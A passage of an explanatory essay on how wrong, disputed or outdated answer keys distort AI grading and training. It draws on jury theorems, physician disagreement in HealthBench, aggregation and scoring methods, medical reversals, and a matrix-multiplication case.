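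The calculation leaves out the five questions in the first column and one in the second on which both are wrong. If their wrong answers differed, those questions would also count as disagreements, and the model would be right in 31% of all disagreements in the first column and 71% in the second.

The keys are equally accurate in both columns, but as the model improves, the key becomes more likely than the model to be wrong when they disagree. This happens once the model is more accurate than the keys, which are 95% accurate here. If more keys are wrong, it happens at a lower model accuracy. If the 15.4% disagreement rate for Humanity's Last Exam were a true error rate, a model that was right 90% of the time would be right in 62% of its disagreements with the key.

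This helps explain the physics audit, in which a very strong model was at fault in only 12 of 250 rejections. But that is no reason to trust a weak model over an expert. If a model is 70% accurate and 5% of keys are wrong, it would be right in only 11% of its disagreements with the key.

The most doubtful assumption is that the model and the expert who wrote the key make mistakes independently. Both find difficult questions hard, so a model is likely to be less accurate than usual where the expert went wrong. They may also make the same mistake for the same reason. In all four attempts at an HLE-Physics problem about an exploding projectile, GPT-5.6-Sol treated the fragments as if they all landed at the same moment. A physicist writing a key in a hurry could easily do that too. A model trained on experts' textbooks, and then on their grades, also has many chances to learn their mistakes.

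Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer as the expert on 40 of the 50 questions with wrong keys and is right on the other 10. If it answers 90% of the remaining 950 correctly, there are 105 disagreements, and the key is wrong in 10 of them, or about 10% instead of 32%. With 98% accuracy on the 950, the share is 34% instead of 72%. Someone who investigated every disagreement would find those 10 wrong keys but miss the other 40, because on those questions the model's answer matches the key.

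## Combining the judgements of experts who disagree

An obvious precaution against wrong answer keys is to ask several experts each question and store the answer most give. A majority vote removes mistakes that only one expert makes, such as the arithmetic slips in the physics benchmarks, but keeps any mistake that most of the experts share.

### Why a majority can be more accurate than its members

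The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. The theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, that each voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. If so, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

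Suppose three experts are each independently right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The table compares this with two less favourable situations.

| Situation | One expert | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts, each right 70% of the time | 70% | 78.4% | 92.2% |
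| All follow one source that is right 70% of the time | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Independent experts, on a question where each is right 40% of the time | 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% |

If every expert repeats the same textbook, extra votes add nothing. If a question tends to mislead experts, extra votes make the result worse.

Experts can make the same mistakes even if they never speak to each other, because they may have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts and methods. When one expert is wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, and the others are more likely to be wrong too.

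In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the evidence points the right way on 90, and each expert is right on those 75% of the time. On the other 10 the evidence is misleading, and each expert is right 25% of the time. A single expert is then right on 70 questions on average, and a majority of three on 77.5. The majority of a very large panel would be right on all of the first 90 but wrong on all 10 misleading ones because, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the group "cannot beat the facts".

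The large panel makes a third as many mistakes as the single expert, so any developer would prefer it. But a single expert would reward the truth on a quarter of the misleading questions, a majority of three on about 16%, and the large panel on none. Voting has removed the random errors and left only systematic ones, which a model can learn because they depend on the question.

### When agreement is evidence of truth

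Developers rarely know whether a panel is competent and independent enough for the theorem to apply. Philosophers have looked for signs that an outsider could check. Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that agreement is good evidence of truth when shared knowledge explains it better than luck, a common bias or a common interest would. Shared knowledge is likely to be the better explanation when the experts use the same standards of evidence, several kinds of evidence seem to support their conclusion, and the people who agree are socially diverse.

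In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller defends the demand for diversity with an imagined case. Scientists agree that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer, and they cite population studies, studies in living organisms and laboratory work, but tobacco companies paid for all of it. Although the evidence is varied, the conclusion could easily be false. Stegenga, another philosopher, thinks that stricter methods of assessing evidence can guard against this without social diversity, and that too much diversity gets in the way.

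Goldman proposed a simpler test, in which a second expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Followers who repeat whatever a guru says add nothing, and the same applies to the experts who all use one source. Miller finds the test unsatisfactory because experts who criticise one another's work and divide the labour depend on each other, yet often reach better conclusions than they would alone.

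Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, has much more confidence in consensus. Vickers considers a claim safe if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. Vickers argues that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned. If that is right, many textbook answers need no further defence.

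Few disputed answer keys have that kind of support, however. In the version of the antibiotic question where five days would be enough, nearly every specialist recommends ten, but many might, if asked, call this a cautious custom rather than a scientific fact. The key lists "ten days" either way. The agreement also meets Miller's conditions poorly, since it rests on an old guideline rather than several kinds of evidence.

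### What physicians disagree about

HealthBench is a collection of health conversations with physicians' rubrics for grading AI responses. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each recording whether one response met one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, so knowing who had graded a response would help little in predicting the verdict. We would expect a larger share if the physicians belonged to rival schools whose members applied their own standards to everything. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% lay at the level of individual cases, though this last share includes differences in quality between responses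 as well as disagreement. Removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points.

The results rule out a simple division into strict and lenient physicians, but there could still be schools that differ on particular questions, because the 2.4% measures only whether a physician passes more responses overall. If one school favoured short antibiotic courses and another favoured long ones, each would pass some responses that the other failed. Their overall pass rates could be identical, with the disagreement appearing only in their grades on individual cases.

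Another of their results is more direct evidence against the idea of rival schools. For some of the conversations, physicians had separately recorded what made the question uncertain.

| Source of uncertainty | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more on questions where medicine is unsettled than on clear ones, even though rival schools of thought should disagree most on the unsettled questions. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. But the criteria may hide some disputes, since two physicians who prefer different treatments can still agree that a response should admit the evidence is uncertain.

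These labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas found nothing else that explained much more. Their best attempt to predict disputes from surface features, such as response length, was only slightly better than chance. A developer therefore can't easily pick out the disputed cases in advance and send them to a larger panel.

Part of the remainder may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. No physician graded the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists rereading biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their earlier verdict only 53% of the time. More graders would average out this inconsistency but would not settle a real disagreement between experts.

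If a question leaves out the patient's age or other illnesses, money is probably better spent adding those details than hiring more physicians to grade the answers. Graders who imagine different patients are in effect answering different questions, so a vote among them means little.

The jury theorem also applies only where some fact makes one verdict correct, and many of the disputes may involve no such fact. Three language models sorted the requirements in HealthBench's criteria, and by majority vote they classed about 70% as normative, meaning that those requirements concern what a response ought to do. The figure is rough, because the models agreed only moderately with each other.

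### How the choice of panel can decide the majority

Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the HealthBench cases, so most disagreements were ties. A third physician would break these ties, but whoever chose that physician would in effect be choosing which grade counts as correct.

Larger panels reduce this problem slowly. Suppose 60% of a large field favours one answer and 40% the other. Three experts drawn at random will produce a majority for the less popular answer 35.2% of the time, and eleven experts will do so 24.7% of the time. Panels that aren't drawn at random can do worse. If a recruiter finds most of its specialists in one country, where the less popular answer is the custom, that answer will nearly always win.

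Sometimes experts also compete over whose opinion should count. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report on the biological effects of atomic radiation, which leading geneticists had drafted as a statement of consensus. According to research by Beatty that Miller summarises, the report masked major disagreements among the geneticists about which doses were safe. The geneticists worried that if they did not present a united front, physicists would claim expertise on radiation safety. They also believed the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty.

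An answer key based on that report would have given one position where its authors held several. Because the geneticists were divided, a panel with different geneticists, or one that included physicists, could have produced a different majority. For a question like this, a developer would therefore need to keep the separate votes and a record of who cast them.

### What a reward does to a 60/40 split

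Suppose 60 out of 100 specialists answer the antibiotic question with "ten days" and 40 with "five days". A developer could use the majority answer as the answer key or, to give the minority view some weight, make the reward equal to the share of specialists who agree with the model. The table shows the average reward for three ways of answering.

| Model's behaviour | Reward from a majority key | Reward equal to the share agreeing |
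|---|---|---|
| Always "ten days" | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| "Ten days" 60% of the time, "five days" 40% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Always "five days" | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Under both schemes, the model does best by always saying "ten days". The second scheme gives the minority answer some credit, but training compares answers, and "five days" always scores below "ten days". After enough training, the model would stop giving the minority answer, and users would not learn that 40% of specialists held it.

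To preserve the split, the developer has to let the model state a probability and then score that statement with a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability earns the highest average score, and strictly proper if every other statement earns less. The quadratic rule, also called the Brier score, is a common example. The developer picks one of the specialists at random and sets *v* to 1 if that specialist says "ten days" and to 0 otherwise. If the model states the probability *q*, it scores

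1 − (*q* − *v*)².

When a share *s* of the specialists says "ten days", the average score works out as

1 − *s*(1 − *s*) − (*q* − *s*)².

Only the last term depends on the model's output, and it is zero when *q* equals *s*. With a 60/40 split, a model scores 0.76 on average if it outputs 60%, 0.67 if it outputs 90%, and 0.60 if it outputs 100%.

The squaring is essential because, if the score were 1 minus the distance between *q* and *v*, the average would be 0.4 + 0.2*q*, and claiming certainty would again earn the highest average.

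The method needs the individual votes, but most datasets keep only one judgement per item. A developer could treat each stored judgement as the vote of a randomly chosen expert in the field, and over many similar questions the average score would still favour reporting percentages honestly. But a model that repeatedly sees the same question with the same stored vote can learn to predict that vote with certainty.

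### How likely the majority is to be right

A model trained this way would learn to report what share of specialists favor each answer. If 60% of them favor "ten days", that does not mean the answer has a 60% chance of being true.

List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, examined how the two are related. Suppose the experts are independent, each is right with probability *p*, and both answers seemed equally likely before the vote. If the majority has *m* more votes than the minority, the probability that it is right is

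*p*^*m* ÷ [*p*^*m* + (1 − *p*)^*m*].

If each expert is right 70% of the time, the majority in a 3–2 vote is 70% likely to be right. The figure is 84% for a 6–4 vote and over 99.99% for a 60–40 vote, although the majority has 60% of the votes in all three cases. The probability depends on how many more votes the majority has than the minority. List points out that, on these assumptions, a vote of 507 to 493 is stronger evidence than a unanimous vote of 12.

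List's general formula also includes how plausible the answer was before the vote. If "ten days" had a 10% chance of being right beforehand, a 6–4 majority would raise that chance to just 38%.

The 507–493 example sounds wrong because such a close vote suggests that the voters are little better than coin tosses. *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* (Romeijn and Atkinson) accounts for this by using the vote itself as evidence of the voters' competence. In this version of the theorem, the size of the panel matters as well as the margin.

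List also considers voters who are more accurate when one answer is true than when the other is. Cautious experts may well be like this. Suppose each specialist recommends ten days 90% of the time when patients need ten days, but also 40% of the time when five would be enough. Six out of ten specialists then vote for ten days. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of ten days are now

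(0.9 ÷ 0.4)⁶ × (0.1 ÷ 0.6)⁴ ≈ 0.10,

which is a probability of about 9%. If ten days were really necessary, about nine of these cautious specialists should have recommended it, and only six did. The majority has voted for ten days, and its vote is good evidence for five.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Developers rarely know how often specialists recommend a treatment that patients don't need. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to use the same kind of clue without knowing this rate. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

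Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much more famous. According to RetailWire, only a third of a group of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) correctly answered "no", so a majority vote gives the wrong answer. But on average the students had expected only 23% to say "no", which made the correct answer the surprisingly popular one. People who know the capital is Harrisburg usually also know that others will think of Philadelphia, while people who think it is Philadelphia have little reason to expect disagreement.

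The rule can also pick the right answer in the antibiotic example. If the ten specialists reason correctly from the rates given above, the six who favour ten days will expect about 75% of their colleagues to do the same. The four who favour five days will expect about 47% to choose ten. The average prediction for ten days is 64%, but only 60% chose it, so five days is the surprisingly popular answer.

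Prelec and colleagues show that, under reasonable assumptions about voters, their rule picks the best answer, while choosing the most popular or most confident answer can fail. In their tests, the rule made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, according to MIT News. It also works on a single question, so a developer doesn't need a record of each expert's past performance. Related methods, known as peer prediction, compare people's answers to produce a training reward.

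The rule depends on someone in the group having the right information. If all ten specialists wrongly say "ten days" and expect everyone else to agree, no answer is more common than they expected, and the rule returns the same wrong answer as a majority vote.

### Weighting experts by reliability

When the same experts answer many questions, a developer can try to give the better ones more influence. Suppose one expert is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, their majority is right 79.2% of the time, so the developer would do better to ignore the two weaker experts. But it is difficult to identify the best expert without already having the answers.

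A method Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates each person's error rates from the votes alone. It can start by provisionally treating the majority answers as correct and counting how often, and in which direction, each person departs from them. It then re-estimates the most probable answers, giving more weight to people who seem to make fewer errors, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

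Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reliability while the language model is learning. They give each annotator (a person who labels training data) a reliability value *β* between 0 and 1, and assume that if there are *K* possible labels,

probability of a label = *β* × (the model's own probability for that label) + (1 − *β*) ÷ *K*.

When *β* is close to 1, the annotator's labels strongly affect the model, and when *β* is close to 0, the training treats them as random guesses. The method adjusts the model and the reliability values together, and it works even when each item has only one label.

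In one test, Ghiasvand and colleagues used Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had marked as personal attacks or not, and deliberately mixed the most and least reliable workers. A small model trained on the majority labels was 84.9% accurate. Dawid and Skene's method raised this to 91.6% and REALM to 93.5%, close to the 96.3% the model reached when trained on the reference answers.

REALM's advantage disappeared on a set of emotion labels from trained raters of similar quality. Expert panels are probably more like those raters than like the mixed crowd. The HealthBench physicians also differed little in how many responses they passed, although this measures leniency, not accuracy. If the experts on a panel are about equally reliable, weighting their judgements can't help much.

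Dawid and Skene's older method can do worse than majority voting when most annotators are poor. Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated one annotator who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time, all labelling the same four-option questions. A model trained on the majority answers scored 43.0%. With Dawid and Skene's method it scored 19.4%, less than random guessing would, because the two unreliable annotators had pulled the estimates towards their answers. With REALM it scored 56.6%.

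REALM can identify the good annotator even when the other two share their mistakes. When the same simulation used two-option questions, those two annotators were each right 10% of the time, so they mostly gave the same wrong answer. A model trained on the majority answers scored 39.3%, and REALM scored 64.8%. The language model's own knowledge may have helped by favouring the good annotator's labels. That knowledge would help less when experts share a mistake, because the model has probably learned the same mistake from their guidelines and textbooks. The specialists who repeat the guideline would agree with one another and with the model. REALM would then probably rate them as reliable and mark down a colleague who correctly says "five days", which would reduce that colleague's influence on other questions too.

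### More agreement without more accuracy

Developers can try to reduce disagreement by having graders discuss their differences or by clarifying the rubric, instead of combining conflicting votes. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes a project in which two experts independently checked whether texts were factually consistent, then discussed every case on which they differed. Their agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.486 to 0.851.

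Thomas and colleagues count this as an improvement in the labels, and they may well be right, since each expert could point out evidence that the other had missed. But the discussion was meant to produce agreement, so the score would have risen even if the more confident expert had simply kept pressing until the other gave in. They also warn that high agreement can hide a shared bias. Miller describes the psychological research on group discussion as mixed: some studies find that groups converge on the truth, and others that they drift towards extremes. A developer who keeps the votes cast before the discussion can at least see how the discussion changed them.

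Clearer rubrics have a similar weakness. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) used five judge models from three companies and found the rubric clauses on which the judges disagreed most. One of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote those clauses and, as a control, an equal number of other clauses in the same way. Han and Kim then measured whether the judges agreed more with each other and whether they agreed more with people.

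On a set of news summaries, the rewritten rubric raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Rewriting the control clauses had almost no effect on agreement, so the gain depended on choosing the disputed ones. But the judges came no closer to the experts' ratings. The measured change was −0.007, and the data were compatible with anything from −0.037 to 0.021.

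One likely explanation is that the new wording led the judges to adopt a single reading of an unclear clause, not necessarily the experts' reading. Judge models may also share blind spots that no rewording would expose. In all three of Han and Kim's datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly less after the disputed clauses were rewritten than after the control clauses were, although each difference was small enough to be chance.

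On HealthBench, the rewriting did not detectably improve agreement among the judges or between the judges and the physicians. Han and Kim compared the judges with the physicians' majority verdict and left out ties. Most disputed HealthBench cases are ties between two physicians, so the comparison covers few of the cases where a clearer rubric might have helped most.

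## Questions whose answers change after grading

Developers may grade with an answer key for years after experts write it. Even a key that the whole panel approved may contradict what the same experts would answer now. The world may have changed, knowledge may have improved, or the question may never have been settled.

### Three ways for a key to go out of date

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *When Benchmarks Age*. A set of test questions released in 2023 asks for the world's most populous country, and its answer key lists China. The correct answer is now India. An answer key like this was once correct, and adding a date to the question would keep it correct.

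In the antibiotic question, where five days is enough, the accepted answer changed because knowledge improved. The answer key's ten days was wrong from the start, but no colleague could have caught the error at the time. Adding a date to the question doesn't help unless it is also changed to ask what guidelines recommended in a given year.

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) includes an example of a question that was never settled, whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. A systematic review, which gathers and weighs all the studies on a question, concluded in 2011 that large, well-designed trials were still needed. Its 2019 update found that the drugs may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly. Grading "yes" as correct in 2011 would have been a guess, even though that answer later turned out to be roughly right.

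A fixed key gives the same grades in all three situations, but the problem with those grades differs. If the world changed, only the grades given after the change are wrong. If knowledge improved, every grade was wrong. If the question was open, the key gave full marks to one side of a debate and none to the other.

Vladika and colleagues also counted how often medical verdicts change. They collected 1,535 questions that Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, had reviewed more than once, and labelled each conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The verdict had changed on 512 questions, or one third. Their totals imply that 237 of these went from "not enough information" to a definite verdict, 160 went the other way, and 115 switched between "supported" and "refuted".

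The most common change was from an open question to a settled one, but confident verdicts also became uncertain fairly often. The one-third figure probably overstates the rate for medicine as a whole, because Cochrane often updates a review when new evidence appears. Another 12,122 reviews had no update.

### A simple model of ageing

Suppose all the keys in a set are right at first, and each year new findings or events overturn a share *r* of those that are still right. After *t* years, the stale share is

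1 − *e*^(−*rt*).

| Share overturned each year | Stale after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 3% | 3% | 14% | 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 39% | 63% |

The model applies the same overturn rate to every key, though real rates always differ somewhat. If half the keys never change and the other half change at 6% a year, the average rate starts at 3%, and 13% of keys are stale after five years, almost the same as with a uniform 3% rate. After twenty years, 35% are stale, compared with 45% under the uniform rate. All the stale keys are in the changeable half, so a developer who can tell the halves apart needs to recheck only that half.

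How often answers change depends on the field. A correctly proved theorem stays true, but the answer to who is president of a country changes on a rough schedule. A medical recommendation may last for decades or be overturned by the first good trial, depending on how strong the evidence was when doctors adopted it. The rate also depends on how often anyone checks, so a field that rarely overturns answers may have excellent ones or may have stopped testing them.

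### Medical reversals

Medicine has some of the best records of overturned answers. A medical reversal occurs when a randomised trial finds that a practice already in use is no better than an older or lesser treatment. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) searched for reversals in JAMA and the Lancet from 2003 to 2017 and in the New England Journal of Medicine from 2011 to 2017.

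The researchers found 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices. Of these, 1,373 tested new practices, so they could not produce a reversal. The other 1,644 tested established practices, and 415 of those had negative results. The researchers then looked for systematic reviews of the same practices and dropped 19 cases that the reviews contradicted, which left 396 reversals.

The researchers report this as 13% of all the trials, but it is 24% of the trials that could have produced a reversal. Neither number is the share of medical practice that is wrong, because researchers are more likely to test a practice that somebody already doubts, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. Systematic reviews confirmed only 209 of the reversals and were inconclusive on 109, and the researchers found no review for the other 78. Some practices also count more than once. For example, heart bypass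 surgery without a heart-lung machine appears twice among the published examples. The count can't supply a value for *r* because it doesn't include how long each practice had been in use.

The rate varies even within medicine. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports 64 reversals in 1,542 trials (4%) published in cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. Much of the difference from the 13% in the general journals arises because two thirds of the cancer trials tested new practices. Among the 495 cancer trials of established practices, 13% were reversals, about half the rate for such trials in the general journals.

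One of the 396 reversals concerns thigh-length compression stockings, which doctors gave to stroke patients to prevent blood clots in the deep veins of their legs. The stockings became widespread after a trial published in 2000. National guidelines recommended them after a stroke, although there was little trial evidence from patients who had just had one.

In 2009, Dennis and colleagues published a large trial in the Lancet of patients who had had a stroke within the past week. Doctors gave 1,265 of them stockings along with routine care, and gave 1,262 routine care alone. Clots formed in 126 patients with stockings (10%) and 133 without (10.5%). Adverse events affected 64 with stockings and 16 without. The trial could have missed a small benefit from stockings, but it clearly showed that they caused more harm than routine care alone.

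An expert writing an answer key from the guidelines in 2008 would have required stockings. The stockings were already ineffective before the 2009 trial, so a model that advised against them in 2008 would have lost marks for good advice. But the model would have had little evidence to offer, and a grader could reasonably have rejected its answer. After the trial, the same model could have cited results from more than 2,500 patients, and a grader using the 2008 key would still have marked it wrong.

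Most changes to guidelines are less dramatic. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 revisions to individual recommendations. The largest group, 541 revisions, added new advice. An older answer key would usually still be right in those cases, but a model would get no credit for including the new advice. Other revisions changed a dose, a threshold or which patients are eligible for a treatment, so an older key can be right for some patients and wrong for others.

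### When the model has newer sources than the key

Suppose 14% of the answer keys in a set are out of date, which is roughly what happens after five years if 3% go out of date each year. One model gives the answer experts believed when they wrote the key on 90% of the questions. Another gives the current answer on 90%. If neither model's mistakes match a key or a current answer by luck, the first model scores 90% but is right on only 77% of the questions. The second scores 77% but is right on 90%, so a developer who relied on the scores would choose the less accurate model.

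Jiang and colleagues measured this effect on five popular benchmarks of factual knowledge. For the questions whose answers change over time, they used software to search the web for current answers, then compared these with the answer keys and with the responses of eight models. By July 2025, 24% to 64% of the keys to these questions no longer matched the current answers. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 8% to 24% of the responses to these questions were up to date but wrong according to the key.

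A benchmark's age alone is a poor guide to how many of its keys have expired. Two of the benchmarks, Natural Questions and BoolQ, were about six years old, but 24% of the time-sensitive keys were outdated in Natural Questions and 64% in BoolQ. If all the keys had been right at release, the expiry rate would be roughly 5% a year for Natural Questions and 16% for BoolQ.

These figures are probably too high. Human reviewers found that the software's "current" answer matched the evidence it had retrieved in only about 90% of the cases they checked, so some of the apparent ageing comes from the software's mistakes. One result looks especially doubtful because it would require GPT-4o-mini to have known nearly every changed fact. The model is recorded as giving the new answer on 24.06% of the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions, and only 24.19% of those questions had outdated answer keys.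 GPT-4o-mini also extracted the current answers from the search results, so its answers may have matched partly because the same model produced both.

Old source material can also make a model more likely to agree with an old answer key. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. Without the passages, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the answer key. With the passages, it agreed with the key 12.2 points more often than with current facts.

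In medicine, the model is often behind the experts. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about guidelines that had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two other plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5, a 2025 model, chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1%, and the other two wrong answers 2.9% combined, so most of its mistakes had once been official advice.

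Accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines instead of dropping sharply at the date a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in training text because older versions have had longer to be quoted. Vladika and colleagues did find that older Cochrane reviews were mentioned more often in the public training data of a model called OLMo 2. Their test of the models themselves is less informative, because eight models gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the changed questions, and guessing among the three possible verdicts would have produced it a third of the time.

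Giving a model the new guideline doesn't fully solve the problem. Zeng and colleagues gave models both the old recommendation and the updated text. According to a judge model, the best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes but fully applied only 77.9%. Much of that gap is probably due to responses leaving out details rather than repeating the old advice. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, fully applied 58.5% of the changes but kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its responses.

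A newly written key is valuable for a model with these habits because it rewards the current guideline over an older one that the model has probably read more often. An old key rewards the answer the model was already inclined to give. The model's explanation may not alert the grader that the answer is outdated. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can defend outdated cancer treatment with evidence that was valid under earlier standards.

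### An expected answer and a proved one

Answer keys for mathematical theorems stay correct longer than keys in any other field. But experts also have opinions about unsolved problems, and someone writing a key may record one of those opinions as the answer.

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices. The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how fast the work grows as the matrices get larger. The textbook method takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices, so its exponent is 3. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and repeating this on blocks of larger matrices lowers the exponent to 2.81. The exponent cannot be below 2 because the product contains *n*² numbers.

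By 2021 researchers had reached an exponent of 2.3728596 for matrix multiplication, according to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021). IFLScience reported that most experts in the field expected the exponent to turn out to be 2. One of them, Chris Umans, told Quanta that it was hard to separate scientific from wishful thinking, and that he wanted the exponent to be 2 "because it's beautiful". Strassen thought 2 was not possible.

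In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-written proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, or 2.25. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) soon gave another proof, which holds in every number system where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. On November 24 OpenAI published a proof that the exponent is at least 9/4, which settled the question.

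Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* outlines the November proof, which begins with a circuit that sorts a list and compares neighbouring items to find repeats. The exponent can't be below 9/4, because one could then compress many such circuits into one, and repeated compression would make that circuit smaller than the proven minimum for this task. OpenAI also put the result into Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. In September, the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had published a construction that would give an exponent of 2, which the theorem now rules out.

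The table shows four questions that an expert could have written in 2021, with the keys that would have seemed natural at the time.

| Question | Key in 2021 | Kind of key | Status after November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the exponent at most 2.81? | Yes | Theorem | Still true |
| What is the lowest exponent proved possible so far? | 2.3728596 | Research record | True in 2021, now outdated |
| Does anyone know the exact exponent? | No | State of knowledge | True in 2021, now outdated |
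| What is the exponent? | 2 | Expectation | False, and already false in 2021 |

A panel of specialists might well have approved all four keys. A judge model would also have treated them alike, because a stored "2" doesn't show whether anyone has proved the answer. A model that answered "nobody knows" in 2021 would have given the best available reply to the last question, but a grader using the key would have marked it wrong.

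### What to reward on an open question

One option is to reward a specific answer, such as "the exponent is 2" or "take it for ten days". This is easy to grade, and people often need a definite answer. A doctor, for example, has to write a number of days on the prescription. But when the truth is unknown, the answer key can contain only the answer experts favour, so the model gets the same reward whether that answer is a well-founded conclusion or a popular guess.

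The best advice can also differ from what is probably true. Suppose there is a 60% chance that five days of antibiotics are enough, and a relapse is four times as bad as taking tablets for five unnecessary days. If the unnecessary days count as 1 unit of harm, prescribing five days has an expected harm of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and prescribing ten has an expected harm of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Ten days is the better advice even though five is probably enough. If the answer key contains only "ten days", a model may learn the sensible advice along with the false belief that five days is probably too short.

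Another option is to reward an accurate report of the debate. A grader can check today whether specialists are divided and what evidence each side has. Cochrane's verdict of "not enough information" is an example. It would have been the right answer key for the children's antibiotics question in 2011, when "yes" and "no" were both guesses.

But a report of the debate becomes outdated when somebody settles the question, as happened with 237 of the 512 changed verdicts. It can also become an easy way to avoid assessing the evidence. In the full set of 16,501 reviews that Vladika and colleagues labelled, "not enough information" was the most common verdict, so a model that always gave it would match 42% of the answer keys. Experts can also misapply the label. When two reviewers checked a sample of the automatically produced labels, they often found "refuted" confused with "not enough information",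 though evidence that a treatment fails is different from a lack of evidence that it works. Even an accurate report can mislead. "Most researchers expect 2" was accurate, but it would have pointed readers to the wrong answer.

A probability can convey both the favoured answer and the doubt about it. Before the proof, for example, a model could have given the exponent a 70% chance of being 2. If the developer eventually learns the truth, it can use the Brier score to reward an honest probability.

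However, the developer may have to wait a very long time. In the Cochrane data, 89% of the questions had only one review, so they had no later verdict to score against. A single outcome also reveals little about how well a model reasons. Under the Brier score, a model that gave "2" a 70% chance would get 0.51 now that the answer is known to be 9/4, and a model that gave it 30% would get 0.91. The second model may have reasoned better or may have been lucky, and the developer would need many settled questions to tell which. Settled questions may also be easier than the ones that stay open.

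Experts' own probabilities have the same weakness. Part of the November proof concerned the size of circuits, on which researchers had made almost no progress since the early 1970s. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Or Zamir on what this means for P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Zamir suggested that if the chance of someone eventually answering it had been 1% the day before, it might now be 5%. He knows the field and his estimate is useful, but nobody can yet say whether 5% was a better estimate than 1% or 20%.

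Vague wording also affects probabilities more than the other two options. A forecaster can't assign a probability to "Do long-term antibiotics help?" until somebody decides how large a benefit counts as help. The 2019 review found a benefit that may be small, so two graders could score the same forecast in opposite ways.

A model can report what experts think, give its own estimate, and recommend an action in the same answer. On the antibiotic question, it might say that most specialists recommend ten days and a minority recommend five, put the chance that five is enough at 60%, and still advise ten. A developer could grade its account of specialist opinion against a survey of specialists, and its advice against the current guideline. Until somebody runs the trial, the developer can grade the 60% only against the specialists' opinions.

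## How training penalises a correct answer that contradicts the key

A key can be wrong because one expert made a mistake, because most experts share one, or because the evidence has changed. Training treats these cases alike because it only compares each answer's score with the average for the model's other answers to the same question. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic grading, most open reasoning models are now trained roughly this way.

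### The calculation with a wrong key

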